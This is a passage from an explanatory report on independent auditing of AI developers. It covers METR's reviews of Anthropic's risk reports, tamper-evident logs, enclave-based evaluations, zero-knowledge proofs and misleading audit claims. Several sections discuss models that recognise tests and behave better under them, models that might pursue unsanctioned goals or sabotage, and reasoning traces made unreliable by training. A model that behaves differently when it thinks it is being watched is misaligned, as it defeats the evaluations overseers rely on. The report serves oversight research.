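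An AI model could behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to. Test questions are often artificial, and a model may notice this and behave better than it would with a real user. Researchers call this ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness. If a fault appears only when the model takes a situation to be real, the test is very unlikely to detect it (d is close to zero), however many questions it contains.

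METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had tested whether the model pursued goals it shouldn't. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour the tests had missed, which suggested there could be more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

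That last piece of evidence resembles the road measurements, because it comes from conditions nobody set up as a test. It is good evidence against frequent or dramatic failures, but much weaker evidence against rare ones. An auditor who can read records of real use, which a customer account does not provide, could also look for less dramatic failures and compare the model's behavior in real use with its behavior in tests.

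### When a finding covers only a part

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate, well-designed test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or organisation from only a partial or simplified unit, such as one component tested alone. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so an auditor who examines only one of these can miss it.

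An auditor's findings can be correct and still miss risks outside what the auditor tested. An auditor might correctly find that the AI company's model never reveals private information in conversation, but when the hospital connects the model to its patient records, the connecting software could show one patient's file to another patient. The auditor might also correctly find that every public product is safe, while the company's engineers write code with an unreleased model that nobody has tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever being released.

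Poor hardware security or governance can also undermine a good test result. A model may pass every safety test while its weights sit on a badly protected server, where a thief could copy them and remove the safeguards. The safety team may run excellent tests, but the results may not reach the people who approve launches until a week after the launch. A similar problem occurred with Anthropic's bioweapon filters, which didn't run on contractors' conversations. An auditor could have measured the filters' accuracy perfectly and missed this gap.

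No single audit can cover everything. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits will specialise, but they want audits across the industry to cover all three areas. Until that happens, an auditor can avoid many of these errors by wording the conclusion narrowly. The hospital can rely on a conclusion such as "The model refused 97% of our requests in March", even though it is less impressive than "the company's AI is safe".

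### Shared blind spots

Even with full access, an auditor will miss some faults, and the damage depends on whether they are the same faults that the company missed. In its general form, the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use allows the company to miss a share pA of faults and the auditor a different share pB. With a correlation of ρ between their misses:

Pr(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

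Suppose each misses 10% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the company misses 100.

| Correlation ρ | Faults that both miss | Faults the auditor catches, out of the 100 the company missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 0.44 | about 5.0% | about 50 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

The middle value comes from the panel of nine AI judges that were worth about two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer a correlation of about 0.44 from that result. The judges were scoring text, not auditing companies, so the figure is only indicative. They came from seven model families, which suggests that buying the auditor's model from another supplier may still leave a good deal of correlation.

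A less skilled auditor can therefore be the better choice. An auditor who misses 30% of faults, independently of which ones the company misses, catches 70 of the 100, while the more skilled auditor, whose misses have a correlation of 0.44 with the company's, catches about 50.

A company and its auditor can have the same blind spots because they share benchmarks or software, not only because they use models from the same family. If both use the same public benchmark, both will miss whatever it leaves out, such as requests in French. If both read files through the same software and it cuts off long documents, neither will see the last pages. An auditor can ask what tools the company used and choose others. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit a low grade for independence if either side won't disclose its technology, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

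They calculate that an internal audit using the same model family as the audited agent finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They assume that the agent and the auditing model each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of the auditing model's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. The auditing model therefore catches only 9.9% of what the agent missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what it catches, which reduces the 9.9% to 5.9%. The average of 3.0% given earlier is lower because it includes two kinds of fault that ordinary, editable logs don't reveal.

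The 5.9% is calculated from these assumptions and isn't a measurement of any real audit. Under other plausible assumptions, Ghanem and Al-Bander get figures from 2.0% to 15.7%. They also leave out any testing the human auditors do themselves, which could be most of the work in a good team.

The comparison between types of audit is more useful than the figure itself. An outside firm using the company's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of the kinds of fault that are hardest to catch, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different technology and equally good records finds and reports 51.6%. This ranking assumes that the internal team reports 60% of its findings, but the outside firm would do better only if that share fell below about 10%.

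### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic from October 2025 to November 2026 are among the fullest public accounts of what an AI auditor can find with different kinds of access. The first review covered a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

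According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its report in August 2025, along with a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed an important capability threshold. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability.

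METR didn't want to rely only on Anthropic's answers, so it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. This is a good way to test a company's statements, because employees who don't know the official answer can't repeat it. But METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is only slight evidence about a company of Anthropic's size.

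The checklist did lead to one important correction. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on that reasoning. If training discourages a model from writing certain things there, the reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

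Anthropic apparently believed its first answer, so it would have repeated the mistake in a signed statement. The mistake came to light because METR asked for details. But METR still depended on Anthropic to investigate honestly, and it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. A company trying to mislead METR could probably have succeeded.

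METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, with some reservations. It thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal bad intentions, since a model might learn to recognise tests without ever mentioning this in its reasoning. During the review, METR's list shrank from six significant issues to three and from 17 minor ones to nine, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

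METR also compared the public report with the unredacted one. The deletions were fairly small, Anthropic had marked each of them, and METR considered them reasonable. It said that, of the deleted material, only the computing estimates and some details about the differences between models mattered to its conclusions. This comparison is valuable because it lets an outsider, such as a hospital, learn how much the missing passages mattered from someone who had read them.

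### The survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical in spring 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests no longer showed what it couldn't do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR examines closely in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

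The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer employees could choose was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero, but a 45% chance would hardly support a claim of very low risk.

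Five of the 16 employees gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that employees might feel pressure to give their employer a reassuring answer, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic didn't contact the other eleven, some of whom may also have misread the question. Any corrections could therefore only make the model look less capable.

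METR then learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this person as saying no. A reader of the public report couldn't have discovered this, and an auditor who only asked managers whether the summary was accurate might well have been told that it was. METR found out because it could ask for details of the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

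METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. But in the summary of its original review, METR said it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

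### Quick checks before a release

Even an auditor with unrestricted access to a model needs tests that are hard enough to show the limits of what it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5, before its release, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. The tasks weren't hard enough for METR to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

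For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran a small number of tests. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final wording. METR disclosed all of this at the top of the page. A reader who noticed only the words "independent, predeployment evaluation" would give the result too much weight.

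### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough of these assessments was METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

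METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

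The main measurement came from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. An auditor who uses the company's own measure can share its blind spots. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Such qualifications are easily lost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

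The access was most clearly useful in METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The numerical difference is tiny, but Anthropic had chosen a factor of 2 as its point of comparison.

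But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR published a table of what it could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding research back.

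Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to achieving it would add to the danger. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular cut. In 2025, METR told readers that only a few of the hidden details mattered to its conclusions. A year later, METR had seen far more information, and readers had to rely much more heavily on its word.

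Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. It did so partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, so the public still has only the company's word for that division. METR at least disclosed the cancellation, as a financial auditor would have to disclose a test that management had prevented.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period of close cooperation and declined an offer. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. These steps are better than silence, but weaker than the accountants' rule that someone considering a job with a client must leave the audit. METR acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

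A second team could read the redacted evidence and say whether it agreed with METR, without publishing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing full audit reports with company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a shorter version. With either step, readers would no longer depend on a single auditor's judgement. Anthropic says it is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. However, a second auditor can check the first one's findings only if it examines the same question.

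The terms have improved in some respects. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a different section of the August report under an older agreement that included a veto, and they expected different terms for METR's future work. EconoTimes reports that under the new arrangement Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

### The companies' case for limits

AI companies have commercial and security reasons for restricting auditors' access. The Frontier Model Forum argues that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and companies should protect their training data and model weights. Weights are very expensive to produce, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Detailed documents about a safeguard can help someone defeat it. The Forum therefore wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive material before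 they receive any.

Repeating a company's full set of tests also takes a lot of computing power and staff time, and qualified assessors are scarce. Even a perfect repeat may not match the original, because advanced models don't always give the same answer twice. The Forum would match the depth of an assessment to the risk, so a model far from any dangerous threshold might need only a targeted check of the company's own work.

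The Forum, which is the companies' own association, calls such checks "confirmation" and distinguishes them from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders choose their own methods. It acknowledges that a review of test designs won't catch errors in running the tests, and that a safeguard may not work the way documents describe. It also says that repeating a test often reveals subtle but important problems. These are good reasons for an auditor to do more than read documents.

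The weak point in the Forum's position is the word "necessary", because someone has to decide what an auditor needs. If the company decides, it can shrink the minimum to whatever it is comfortable sharing. METR couldn't have known in advance that it needed the details of a follow-up to a staff survey. An auditor who must justify each request will mostly find problems they already suspected.

### Secure rooms and legal protection

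Much of the concern about secrecy is that copies will leave the company's premises, but auditors can often examine material without taking a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under controlled conditions.

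Model weights can also stay on the company's computers. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors send their analyses to those computers and get back only the results. The auditor can then examine or retrain a model without holding a file that someone could steal. Brundage and colleagues propose using AI to summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to read. This is less convincing when the company supplies the AI, because the auditor would again be relying on the company's technology for information about the company.

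All of these arrangements carry some risk. Each extra person with access could leak information, though a team of six adds little risk at a company where hundreds of employees may have similar access. A secure room also gives the company control over the equipment and a record of everything the auditor looks at, which could discourage the auditor from pursuing an awkward question. The auditor should be able to bring some of their own tests and keep confidential notes.

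Testers who work without the company's invitation need a different kind of protection. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack has to ask it for that help, which makes the researcher look much like an attacker. The company may close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", which are promises or laws that protect people who test systems in good faith. They would limit the protection to testers who follow established good practice, and word it so that nobody escapes responsibility for real harm.

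A safe harbour protects only the use of access that a tester already has. With one in place, an independent researcher could have tested Anthropic's public products for gaps in the bioweapon filters without fear of a lawsuit, but would still have needed a contractor's account to find the gap that existed.

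## The written record that turns an audit into evidence

Even an auditor with full access and well-chosen tests has to convince people who didn't see the tests run. A hospital relying on the audit, for example, has only the auditor's assertion unless a written record supports the report. A good record lets a competent stranger trace each conclusion back to the evidence and reach the same conclusion from it.

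Financial auditors in the United States have to meet the first half of this test. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires their working papers to contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the auditors did, when and how extensively they did it, what they found and concluded, and who did and reviewed the work. "Experienced" means the reader understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. The nearest equivalent for AI would be someone who has run model evaluations and knows the field where people use the product. The PCAOB adapted the rule from a standard for audits of US government bodies.

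Several other rules in AS 1215 stop auditors from tidying up the file:

- Auditors must keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion, along with a record of what they did about it.
- A team member who disagrees with the conclusion should document the disagreement.
- The file must identify the items tested. If the auditor checked every 40th invoice starting with number 452, the file should give both numbers.
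- If the file doesn't show that the auditor did a piece of work, an oral explanation is not enough to prove it.
- Auditors must keep the file for seven years. Once it is closed, they can add to it but not delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason.

According to the Federal Register (2024), the PCAOB has cut the time auditors have to assemble the final audit file from 45 days after the report to 14. This gives an auditor less time to improve the file after learning that something has gone wrong.

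The second half of the test is that a stranger can repeat the work, which AS 1215 does not require. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits documented in enough detail for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce the method and verify the results. Repeating an AI audit also requires the company to preserve the version of the model that the auditor tested.

A hospital relying on an AI audit will probably never read the auditor's file. Investors don't read financial auditors' working papers either, but PCAOB inspectors and the next auditor can, so a careless auditor runs some risk of being caught. Nobody yet has a comparable right to inspect the files of the audits promised under the White House accord, so even a perfect record might do little to discipline the auditor.

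### One claim and its file

Suppose a company claims on its website that its medical assistant "tells users to seek emergency care in at least 99% of conversations that describe a stroke or heart attack." A hospital wants to rely on this claim, and an auditor checks it. The table shows what a complete file for this invented audit would contain.

| Link in the chain | What the file contains | What a reader can't tell without it |
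|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The sentence above, copied word for word from the website on 2 March | Whether the auditor checked this claim or an easier one |
| Criterion | The first reply must tell the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department; the claim fails if more than 20 replies in 2,000 don't | What counted as a failure, and how many failures were too many |
| Version and dates | Version 4.2, with the instructions and filters of 9 March, tested through a customer account on 16–18 March | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
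| Procedure | A plan dated 10 March: emergency doctors write 1,000 conversations in English and 1,000 in Spanish, and two nurses grade each reply separately | Whether the auditor chose the test after seeing what the product would pass |
| Raw results | All 2,000 conversations, replies and grades: 1,958 passes and 42 failures | Whether the total is right |
| Exceptions | 35 of the failures were in Spanish and 7 in English; 11 conversations timed out, and the auditor ran them again | Whether a good average hides a bad result for one group, or the auditor dropped awkward cases |
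| Judgement | One auditor wanted to pass 9 replies that advised seeing a doctor the same day; the lead auditor failed them because a stroke can't wait | Whether the conclusion depended on a close call |
| Company's reply | The company accepts the finding and explains that it had tested only in English | Whether the company disputes the finding, and why it missed the problem |
| Repair and retest | The company released version 4.3 on 14 April; in late April it failed 8 of 1,000 new Spanish conversations and 3 of 500 new English ones | Whether the fault is still there |

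The auditor concludes that the claim was false for version 4.2, which gave the right advice in 97.9% of conversations. An outsider can check this without trusting the auditor's judgement, because even if the 9 disputed replies had passed, 33 failures would have remained, which is over the limit of 20.

The file is also more useful to the hospital than a pass or fail result. Version 4.2 met the standard in English, with 99.3% correct, but reached only 96.5% in Spanish. If 400 Spanish-speaking patients a year described these symptoms to it, it would fail to tell about 14 of them to seek emergency care. A hospital with no Spanish-speaking patients might reasonably have bought version 4.2 anyway.

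The retest shows why a reader needs the counts. Eight failures in 1,000 is a rate of 0.8%, which is within the 1% the standard allows, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.35% to 1.6%. The repair clearly helped in Spanish but may not have brought the product up to 99%. If the report had stated only that the company had "resolved the issue", the hospital would have had no reason to ask for a larger sample. The auditor also needed new conversations for the retest, because the company had seen the old ones and could have corrected only those.

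The date on the plan matters because it shows whether the auditor chose the test before seeing the results. Suppose a product that falls short has a 10% chance of passing any one reasonable test by luck. An auditor who commits to a single test will report the problem 90% of the time. If the auditor instead runs five such tests and reports only the most favourable, the chance of reporting the problem drops to 59%, assuming that luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another. The product will pass the other 41% of the time, even though every published number is accurate. Scientists guard against this by registering their plans before they collect data, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors do the same.

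A fixed plan shouldn't stop an auditor from following up on a surprising result. If the nurses had noticed that the assistant did badly with slang, the auditor could have added 200 conversations containing slang. The auditor would only need to record in the file that they were added later, and why.

The audit file should include the company's reply, even when the auditor rejects it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors and supply missing context, with their objections and the auditor's answers on record. This is fairer to the company, and it also exposes pressure on the auditor, because a reader can compare the draft with the final report and see what changed after the company commented.

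### Who could have changed the record

In the invented audit, the auditor collected the main evidence directly, which isn't always possible. If a company claims that its safety filter ran on every conversation last April, the auditor can no longer observe whether it did. The evidence is a log on the company's computers, and someone at the company could have edited it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records from 0 to 3 according to who could have falsified them without detection.

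| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account, such as an AI agent's summary of its work | The system, and anyone who controls it |
| 1 | Ordinary logs kept by the provider | The provider, or whoever operates the computers |
| 2 | Signed logs whose fingerprints an outside witness holds | A provider that makes up an entry before handing over its fingerprint |
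| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | Someone who has broken the hardware's protection |

An audit's evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If the filter's log is grade 2 but a manager typed the list of products it covers into a spreadsheet, the claim that the filter covered everything has grade 1 evidence at best.

The fingerprint in grade 2 is a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, 64 of them in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. To protect a log, the company can calculate each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. Altering an entry from 3 April would then change every later hash.

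The company could still rewrite the entry and recalculate all the hashes after it. Witnessing makes this detectable. The company sends its latest hash, say every hour, to an outside body, which stores it with the date. The witness learns nothing about the conversations, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to a log. If the company later changes an earlier entry, the new log won't match the hashes the witness kept. Public registers of the certificates that identify websites already work in much the same way.

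A witnessed log proves that an entry hasn't changed since the company made it, but not that the entry was true. A company could run the filter on half of its conversations, record that it ran on all of them, and still send off a valid hash.

Attestation ties the record to the software that produced it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip and vouches for that chip in a published certificate. The chip derives a private signing key from the secret numbers. When a program starts in a protected area called an enclave, the chip encrypts the program's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The system takes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the agreed software.

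The comparison works only if the outsider knows which software a hash belongs to. Ideally, the code is public, and anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. Otherwise the outsider learns that the enclave is running some fixed program without learning what the program does.

Attestation still requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that recent designs have gained speed partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This is a weakness when an AI company runs the enclave in its own building, because the company has physical access to the chip.

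Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations suggest that moving from grade 1 to grade 2 is often the important step. In their example, an auditor who is appointed by a regulator and shares no AI technology with the company, but has only ordinary logs, finds and reports at least 85.9% of the two kinds of fault that leave traces in those logs. The same auditor finds none of the two kinds that can be detected only with tamper-evident records, such as an employee rewriting the log. Moving from grade 2 to grade 3 adds nothing in their example, because none of the four kinds of fault involves inventing entries from the start. These results follow from their assumptions about what each kind of record can reveal. Still, hashing and witnessing cost little, and an auditor who uses only ordinary logs has no good way to tell whether someone changed them.

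### Genuine records that cover only part of the matter

A record that is impossible to forge can still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that observed 3,413 public web addresses a total of 4,734 times and hashed what it received. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its built-in limit. The hash of each shortened copy was genuine, but signing it, having it witnessed and producing it in an enclave would not have made it evidence about more than the first part of the file.

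The same could happen with the safety filter. A flawless log might show that the filter ran on every conversation in the public app, while contractors reached the model by another route that wasn't logged. Attestation doesn't solve this either. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. An auditor who checked only that the right package was installed would have missed the problem.

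They therefore want every important record to carry a statement of its scope, which says whether the observation finished, what group of items it was drawn from, and what the auditor left out and why. Without this statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record contains. They summarise this as "unknown scope is not coverage". For the filter, the statement might be "all conversations in the public app from 1 to 30 April; contractor and internal accounts excluded because they use a separate system". A hospital reading this would at least know to ask about the separate system.

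### Audits in sealed hardware

Researchers have run entire AI tests inside enclaves since at least 2024. This lets the company keep its model secret and the auditor keep the questions secret, so that the questions don't end up in the model's training data. Xu and colleagues, cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

An early prototype was slow and expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three safety and ability tests on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave, using 500 prompts per test. The enclave signed a result linking the hashes of the model, the test and the score. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar computer without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The often-quoted overhead of 21.7 times compares the last two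 figures; the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, mainly because it had to run the model on ordinary processors. It also needed a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full model.

Newer graphics chips have built-in protection that removes most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, switched the protection on and off on the same machine and found that it slowed well-configured models by about 1% to 3%. Poor configurations slowed by 30% to 40%, and training slowed by 10% to 13%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection would withstand an attack. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives similarly low figures for an earlier generation of chips, so speed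 is probably no longer the main obstacle.

Trask and colleagues used such a chip to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret questions. Two years earlier, the UK's AI institute and Anthropic had run a trial with an old model, GPT-2, and five rows of data. The Gemini test used a reserve set of questions about subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, which no model had ever processed. Google loaded the model into the enclave, and AVERI, an auditing research institute where Brundage works, supplied the encrypted questions and graded the answers. A Singapore government institute ran a second test with its own questions.

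The trial was an advance, but AVERI still had to take some things on trust. Google couldn't remove all of its proprietary code from the software that ran the model, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything in the enclave. The trial ran on Google's cloud, and a Google service signed and checked the attestation. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google. Trask and colleagues disclose the technical gaps and plan to close them. They also report that most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and code review, which faster chips won't speed up.

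An enclave can also contain the auditor. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), an AI auditor reads a company's private code and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A limit of about 40 questions keeps the leaked information to at most 80 bits, far too little to copy the code. Both sides sign a chain of hashes covering every file the auditor reads, so the company can't later deny what it showed.

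Rowstron tried this on the published code of 21 computer science papers, taking about 20 to 85 minutes for each. When the system received the wrong paper for a piece of code, it correctly answered every time that they didn't match. But 18 of the 63 answers to three other questions, such as whether the code was complete, also changed, even though the code was the same. The hash chain can show exactly which files the AI auditor read and what it answered, but it doesn't make those answers reliable. Rowstron also simulated the enclave and sent the code to an outside AI model, so the trial tested the method more than its secrecy.

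### Proof without sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. It removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies these proofs to AI audits. The company first publishes a commitment, which works rather like a hash and ties the company to one exact model. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The company then runs the model on them and produces a proof that the committed model gets the reported score, so it can't switch to a better-behaved model after seeing the test.

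A proof takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in less than half a second. These times are sums of separately measured parts, not measurements of a complete run, and each covers only 512 tokens. At 131 seconds each, proofs for the 2,000 medical conversations would take about three days on one graphics chip, even if every conversation were 512 tokens or fewer. The leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

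The auditor must also be able to express the test as a formula. A proof can show the probability the model assigns to a particular refusal, but it can't replace two nurses judging whether a reply would send a stroke patient to hospital.

Similar proofs could show that a company answered a customer's question with the model it advertised instead of a cheaper one. Wang (2026) projects in *NanoZK* that proving a single run of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes. For now, such proofs suit occasional checks on small models. An auditor of a leading model would do better to use an enclave or, more cheaply, to open a customer account and compare the answers.

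### What the public report should contain

Most readers see only the public report. Brundage and colleagues want a standard structure that covers the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. The hospital also needs to know who paid, who could change the text and when the conclusion expires. For the medical assistant, all of this fits in a paragraph:

> Version 4.2 told users to seek emergency care in 97.9% of 2,000 written conversations describing a stroke or heart attack, so the company's published figure of 99% was wrong. Most of the failures were in Spanish. After a repair, version 4.3 did so in 99.3% of 1,500 new conversations, but that was too few conversations to confirm the 99% figure in Spanish. The auditor wrote and graded all the tests, and gives reasonable assurance only on the result for version 4.2. The audit did not cover voice calls,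 other languages or other medical advice. The conclusion expires if the company changes the model, its instructions or its filters. A group of hospitals paid for the audit. The company could correct facts and ask for security details to be removed, but could not block or edit the conclusions.

Companies have more reason to shorten the list of exclusions than any other part of the record. A reader who sees "the medical assistant passed its audit" will naturally assume that the audit covered voice calls. If the company had refused without good reason to allow tests of voice calls, Brundage and colleagues would want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. Refusing would then no longer be an easy way to keep a weak product out of an audit.

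The expiry condition is less familiar in other kinds of audit. An AI product can change every week, unlike a company's accounts for a past year. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse or be downgraded automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold, and they suggest a public website showing the current status of each company's audits. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a lapse or downgrade. If every small update cancelled the audit, companies would either delay useful repairs or stop reporting changes.

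They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, and cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve audit quality. A signature makes it harder for a well-known firm to lend its name to an audit that a subcontractor carried out.

Some material has to stay out of the public report. In the medical example, this might be a phrase that reliably turns off the safety filter. A careful redaction shows where text was removed and why, such as "two paragraphs removed: security". Someone who has read the full version should state whether the missing material affects the conclusion, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

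Hashes can make redaction safer. The auditor can publish a hash of each paragraph of the full report on the day of signing. If a court or regulator later obtains the redacted paragraphs, it can confirm that they are the ones the auditor wrote. The auditor should add random characters to each paragraph before hashing it. Otherwise, if the only hidden part were a number from 1 to 100, anyone could hash all hundred versions and see which one matched.

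### HireVue and "audit washing"

The HireVue audit shows what can happen when a company describes an audit more broadly than the written record supports. HireVue sells software that employers use to interview job applicants on video and score their answers. For several years the scores depended partly on applicants' facial movements. In 2019 EPIC, the privacy group, complained about the software to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue then hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit the software.

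When HireVue announced the result in January 2021, it also said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. Its press release quoted the auditor's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". An employer reading this could easily have concluded that an independent expert had tested HireVue's products and found them unbiased.

The audit was much narrower. According to Brookings, the consultancy relied on documents and interviews about one assessment and ran no tests. The audit therefore couldn't establish whether applicants of different races or sexes with similar abilities got similar scores. It also didn't support claims about other assessments or about the facial analysis that had caused most of the controversy.

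Talking to the people a product affects is a sensible way to start an audit, because they may raise problems the engineers never considered. The auditor can then test for those problems. In HireVue's case, the published conclusion came without such tests. If the assessment had been biased in a way that neither the documents nor the interviews revealed, the auditor would probably have written the same conclusion. This is why critics regarded the audit as closer to an endorsement than to evidence.

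"Audit washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using an audit to make a product appear more thoroughly checked than it was. This can happen even when the auditor is honest, because a company can leave the audit's scope out of a press release that far more people will read than the report that accurately describes it.

The chain of records would have made the exaggeration much easier to spot. HireVue made a claim about its assessments in general, but the record covered only one. The phrase "as advertised" made the company's own promises the standard, with no figure for how large a difference between groups would count as unfair. There were no test results for an outsider to check or reproduce.

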